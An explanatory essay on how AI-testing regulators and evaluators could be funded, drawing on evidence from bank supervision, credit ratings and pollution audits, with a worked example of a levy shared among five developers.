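As of December 2026, the American centre that tests frontier AI depends on money that Congress votes each year, while New York plans to charge large developers for its new office. The FRONTIER Act would have each large developer hire and pay its own assessor. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on regulation, holds that how a regulator's budget is decided matters more than whether the money comes from taxpayers or industry, and the evidence mostly supports this. Industry money seems to do most harm when the firm being examined can switch to another examiner and pay that one instead.

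### What the AI testers have to spend

Press reports give the American centre's budget as either $10 million or about $15 million a year. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million that Congress appropriates. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computing, which it says the centre is spreading over two years. So the Associated Press says Britain's institute has about eight times as much money, while Transformer says almost six times. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

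A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million for the American centre. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. In June 2026 some members of the House tried to get closer to that figure through another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Under a House rule, a bill may not give an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the centre, so the bill now proposes that amount. If the centre has to repay its loan out of later appropriations, part of any increase will go towards the repayments.

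The size of a regulator's budget can matter as much as who pays for it. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) used records of Federal Reserve supervisors' hours to estimate how supervision affects banks' risk. It found that supervision significantly affected risk, that the Federal Reserve's supervisory resources were tight around the 2008 crisis, and that average risk across all banks rose when the Federal Reserve moved staff towards the largest banks after 2008. These results depend on the assumptions of a model of how supervisors allocate their time, but they suggest that an underfunded supervisor has to leave some firms poorly watched, however independent it is.

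### Who gains leverage

Each way of funding the regulator lets someone put pressure on it, and may also tempt it to behave badly without any pressure.

| Way of paying | Who gains leverage | What it tempts the regulator to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly appropriation | Legislators, the president and anyone who can lobby them | Avoid offending the people who vote on its budget |
| Levy, with the total set by legislators | The same people, although firms pay | The same |
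| Levy, with the total set by the regulator | The largest payers, though less directly | Spend too much |
| Fee for each approval | Every applicant | Approve |
| Fee for each hour of work | Firms that apply often | Work slowly |
| Payment to an evaluator that the firm chooses | That firm | Keep the client happy |

Governments fund bank supervision in most of these ways. Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast (2007), in *Who Pays for Banking Supervision?*, found that public funding was more common where the central bank was the supervisor, while levies on banks were more common where a separate agency was. Some countries used both, and the trend was towards charging the banks. Publicly funded supervisors also tended to be accountable to parliament.

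Appropriations do serve a democratic purpose, because voting on the budget each year gives a legislature a regular occasion to ask what the agency did with the last one. *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that American bank regulators' income from fees and central bank profits leaves them unaccountable to Congress and reduces the White House's influence over them.

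Income outside the yearly budget is also less secure than it looks if the president controls the agency's head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over consumer protection from the Federal Reserve after the 2008 crisis, can draw money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal limit. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in May 2024. In February 2025 the president put his budget director in temporary charge of the bureau, and the new head, who wanted a smaller bureau, requested no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the limit by almost half.

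### The supervisor of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the two big American companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. From 1992 to 2008 the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight supervised them. The two companies paid for the office through a levy, but the office could collect and spend only what Congress approved each year. This is industry funding on the usual classification, but in practice the companies could influence the budget in two ways, as the only payers and by lobbying Congress, which set the amount.

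Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent more than $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008, or about $16 million a year, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis. Their supervisor's whole budget in 2003 was about $30 million.

The clearest evidence linking this lobbying to the budget comes from the supervisor's investigation of Fannie Mae's accounts, completed in 2006. The supervisor reported that Fannie Mae's managers had told their lobbyists to get language into a spending bill that would cut the supervisor's funding until its director was replaced. The supervisor was in conflict with the company it was accusing, so its account is not impartial. Still, it describes a specific use of the annual budget to influence an ongoing examination.

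The attempt did not stop the examination. Fannie Mae's chief executive left in December 2004, and the company later paid a $400 million penalty. The supervisor also had problems that a secure budget would not have solved. Congress had written very low capital requirements into law. For mortgages that the companies guaranteed but did not own, the minimum was 0.45% of their value. The supervisor also could not close either company.

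In July 2008 Congress replaced it with the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which can charge the companies without waiting for an appropriation. Six weeks later the government took control of both companies, and the Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them. The change came too late to show whether the new funding arrangement would have helped. The earlier arrangement is good evidence for the OECD's view, because the levy gave the supervisor little protection while legislators still set the total.

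### Fees and the choice of supervisor

In the United States, the Comptroller of the Currency gets almost all its money from fees on national banks, and most state banking departments charge fees too. A bank that switches between a state and a national charter changes its supervisors and takes its fees with it. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge banks nothing for supervision.

Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, use data on American banks to study how fees affect supervisors. Banks that pay more are also bigger, and big banks differ from small ones in many other ways, but jumps in the fee schedules make it possible to compare banks of similar size that pay different fees. New York's fees, for example, jump when a bank's assets reach $50 million, so a bank with $51 million in assets pays noticeably more than one with $49 million but is otherwise much the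 same. If supervisors consistently treated the banks just above such thresholds more gently, size could hardly explain it. The comparison would fail only if banks that carefully stayed below the threshold were also unusual in other respects.

Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, used the same features of the schedules to study how a bank's rating changes when it switches supervisor. The study covers examinations from 1993 to 2012 of banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets. Banks want a rating of 1 or 2 because a 3, 4 or 5 brings more frequent examinations and often higher fees.

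Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at their next examination, compared with about two-thirds of those that switched to a state charter. Among state banks rated 3, a third of those that kept their charter improved, compared with half of those that switched to a national charter. After adjusting for the banks' finances, Rezende found that switching from a national to a state charter cut the chance of a rating of 3 or worse from 12% to 5%, and switching the other way cut it from 13% to 4%.

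These differences could arise without any leniency. Supervisors are supposed to turn away weak applicants, so the banks that switch may already have been recovering. Rezende therefore looked for a reason to switch that was unrelated to a bank's health, and used the difference between the fees it would pay under each charter. Poorly rated banks often pay more, so instead of using actual fees, Rezende calculated what each bank would have paid if banks differed only in size. By this method, switching raised a bank's chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100%.

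An effect that large is a reason for caution. The method assumes that fees affect ratings only by making banks switch charters. If supervisors are kinder to banks that pay more, as a critic of fees would expect, the estimate is wrong. Rezende also had to apply the states' 2013 fee schedules to all 20 years. When Rezende used the full scale from 1 to 5, state banks that took a national charter got slightly worse ratings, mainly because many banks rated 1 became 2s.

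The banks' later failures are more persuasive evidence. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched regulators were more likely to fail, which suggests their ratings were too generous. Colonial Bank, the best-known case, left the Comptroller for a state charter in 2008, when the Comptroller was preparing to downgrade it, and failed in 2009.

A new supervisor may be lenient through ignorance or delay, even if it has no wish to attract fees. Silverton Bank took a national charter in August 2007 with a rating of 2, although the Comptroller's examiners had noticed significant weaknesses. The Comptroller did not fully examine the bank until June 2008, and then rated it 5. By then 17 months had passed since the bank's last full examination, and the limit was 12. In the case of Vineyard Bank, an official at the Comptroller's office said it had not known about steps the previous supervisors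 had taken to deal with the bank's problems.

Letting banks switch supervisors has benefits too. *Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen 2003) found that supervisors seem to specialise, and that a bank changing its strategy can improve its performance by moving to a supervisor that suits it. Switching also lets banks get away from examiners who reject anything unfamiliar to avoid trouble, a habit that helps neither depositors nor borrowers. Rosen and Rezende could both be right, because Rosen studied how banks performed and Rezende studied how supervisors rated them.

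The Cato Institute disputes the idea that competition between supervisors caused the 2008 crisis, pointing out that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Lehman Brothers and Britain's Northern Rock could not choose their supervisors. This is a good argument against blaming the whole crisis on banks switching supervisors, but it does not show that switching was harmless at the banks that did it.

A company that pays a large share of a regulator's fees can also be a problem even if it never leaves. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which took over savings and loans in 1989, got between 12% and 15% of its income from Washington Mutual. Senate investigators found that its examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there from 2004 to 2008, but that the agency had done little to make the company correct them. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history.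 The agency's leaders also believed in light supervision, so fees may explain only part of their inaction. Congress abolished the agency in a 2010 law. According to the *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks*, that law also generally bars a bank from changing its charter while it is under a serious enforcement order. A bank may still be able to change regulators by converting before an order is issued.

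The rotation study of state and federal examiners also compares supervisors who charge banks fees with supervisors who don't. Rehm's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports an early suspicion that state regulators were more lenient because they relied on the banks' fees, though the study found stronger evidence that local economic conditions mattered.

### When a firm hires its own examiner

Several developers already use outside evaluation firms, much as the FRONTIER Act would require. The Associated Press notes that the developers can limit what those firms see or stop using them. Nguyen and colleagues call credit ratings the closest analogy.

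A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. The agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's switched for corporate bonds in 1974, so for a few years the two rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties.

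*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match, but only for the bonds that gave it the most reason to be generous, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. This is unusually good evidence that who pays affects ratings, because Moody's, which charged issuers throughout, provides a comparison that accounts for other changes in the bond market. The study does not show which agency's ratings were more accurate.

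The consequences were worst in mortgage securities, where a few banks brought the agencies a lot of business and could take each deal to whichever agency gave the best rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models and falling house prices also contributed to the downgrades.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues persuaded the state's regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories for two years. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the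 second year accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new one, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat measurements. But it does show that private examiners can report honestly about firms that ultimately pay for their work.

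AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution measurements. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure its smoke again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they used different tests. An evaluator who wanted to please a client could choose the easier test and defend the choice.

### Sharing $100 million among five developers

Suppose a regulator of frontier AI has a fixed budget of $100 million a year, and the law requires five developers to fund it in proportion to their revenue. The table shows what each would pay, what the other four would pay if the largest developer left the country's market, and what each would save if legislators cut the budget by $20 million.

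| Developer | Share of revenue | Yearly levy | Levy if A leaves | Saving from a $20 million cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | $50 million | – | $10 million |
| B | 30% | $30 million | $60 million | $6 million |
| C | 10% | $10 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| D | 6% | $6 million | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| E | 4% | $4 million | $8 million | $0.8 million |

Suppose instead that the regulator charges $5 million for each model it approves, and that the five developers submit 20 models a year, ten of them from A. If it approves them all, it also collects $100 million. But each refusal costs it $5 million, or 5% of its budget, and if it refused all of A's models, it would have to dismiss half its staff. The regulator's managers would know this without A having to threaten them.

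Under the levy, the regulator loses no income when it refuses a model. If A earns less because its model is off the market, the formula makes its rivals pay more of the bill the following year, and the total stays at $100 million. A non-refundable charge for each submission would also remove the reward for approval, but the regulator would have a reason to encourage submissions because its income would depend on how many it received. An hourly charge, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, rewards slow reviews.

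Fixing the total still leaves A with leverage over the regulator. If A refuses to pay while it disputes its bill in court, the regulator loses half its cash, whereas a dispute with E would cost it only 4%. If A threatens to leave the country, the other four can expect their bills to double, so they have a reason to support whatever concession would keep A there. A also gains most from a smaller budget, because it saves 50 cents of every dollar that legislators cut, compared with 4 cents for E.

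A may care more about delays to its models than about the levy itself. If E, the smallest of the five, earned $5 billion, which is the revenue threshold for the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties, the five would earn $125 billion in total. The levy would take 0.08% of that. A delay to a major model could cost A far more than $50 million. A would therefore probably lobby for a smaller budget so that the regulator had fewer or less capable examiners, and would be willing to spend more than $10 million a year on lobbying for it.

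Changing the formula helps only a little. Suppose the law capped each developer's share at 30% of the total. A and B would pay $30 million each, and the other three would have to pay $40 million between them, double what they pay under the original formula. Equal shares of $20 million would raise E's bill fivefold and might discourage new competitors. Taxpayers could instead cover the $20 million that A no longer pays, but that part of the budget would then depend on legislators.

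### Which protections would help?

A budget set for several years gives legislators and lobbyists fewer chances to threaten it. If Congress approved the annual $100 million for three years at a time, a developer angry about a decision in the first year would have to wait until the third to retaliate through the budget. But a fixed sum suits an industry that changes slowly better than it suits AI. If the cost of testing a model to the same standard doubled every year, $100 million in the third year would buy a quarter as much testing as in the first. The law could allow the total to rise with the number of models or the cost of computing, using figures the regulator could not inflate.

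A reserve helps a regulator withstand a sudden loss of income. In the example, a regulator with $50 million in reserve could keep working at full strength for a year while A withheld its share. Without a reserve, it would have to start cutting spending within weeks and might prefer to settle with A. A large reserve also tempts legislators who need money for something else, so the law would have to specify who may use it.

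Compulsory payment removes the simplest threat a developer can make, which is to stop paying. A tax authority can collect a levy with interest, and the penalties for not paying can be the same as for unpaid taxes. This matters more for AI than for banks, because outside evaluators of AI now depend on contracts that a developer can end. But compulsory payment doesn't stop a firm from moving to another regulator, so it works best where the law gives each developer only one. If private assessors compete for clients, a developer can still choose which one to pay.

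If assessors are assigned at random, clients can't choose them. An assessor then can't keep a client by being lenient, so even weak penalties may be enough to deter it from hiding faults. Suppose instead that clients choose, and an assessor that earns $2 million a year from each client hides a fault to keep one. If a public body repeats a fifth of all assessments and revokes the licence of any assessor it catches, and the licence is worth $20 million, hiding the fault costs the assessor $4 million on average, which is more than the client's annual fee. If the body revokes the licence only one time in ten when it catches an assessor, the average cost falls to $0.4 million, and the assessor does better to hide the fault.

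The remedy needs more than a few assessors. If only three firms can test a frontier model, each will assess the same five developers again within a year or two, and might still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The firms may also hope to sell the developers other services, and a law would have to forbid such sales. Developers would object to giving a new assessor access to unreleased models every year, and each assessor would need time to learn the company's systems.

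If only part of the work can be free of industry money, there is a good reason to choose the writing of standards, as Nguyen and colleagues propose: a lenient standard benefits every developer at every test, while a lenient examiner benefits one firm at a time. Writing standards is also much cheaper than testing, so taxpayers could afford it. But a yearly appropriation would leave the standard writers as exposed to pressure from Congress and the president as the American centre is today. A grant fixed for several years would reduce that risk, and several independent donors might reduce it further, although the donors' own views on AI could influence the standards.

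Nguyen and colleagues would also have developers promise, in a single agreement, several years of funding together with access to their models, including those they use only internally. At present developers grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. An evaluator with a guaranteed income can do very little without a model to test, and a developer that wanted to avoid an awkward finding would probably find it easier to delay access than to stop a payment. Under the combined agreement, withholding either would be an open breach of contract. But the developer could still decline to renew the contract, which gives an evaluator that hopes for a renewal a reason to be lenient in its last year. Only a law that required both payment and access would remove that reason.
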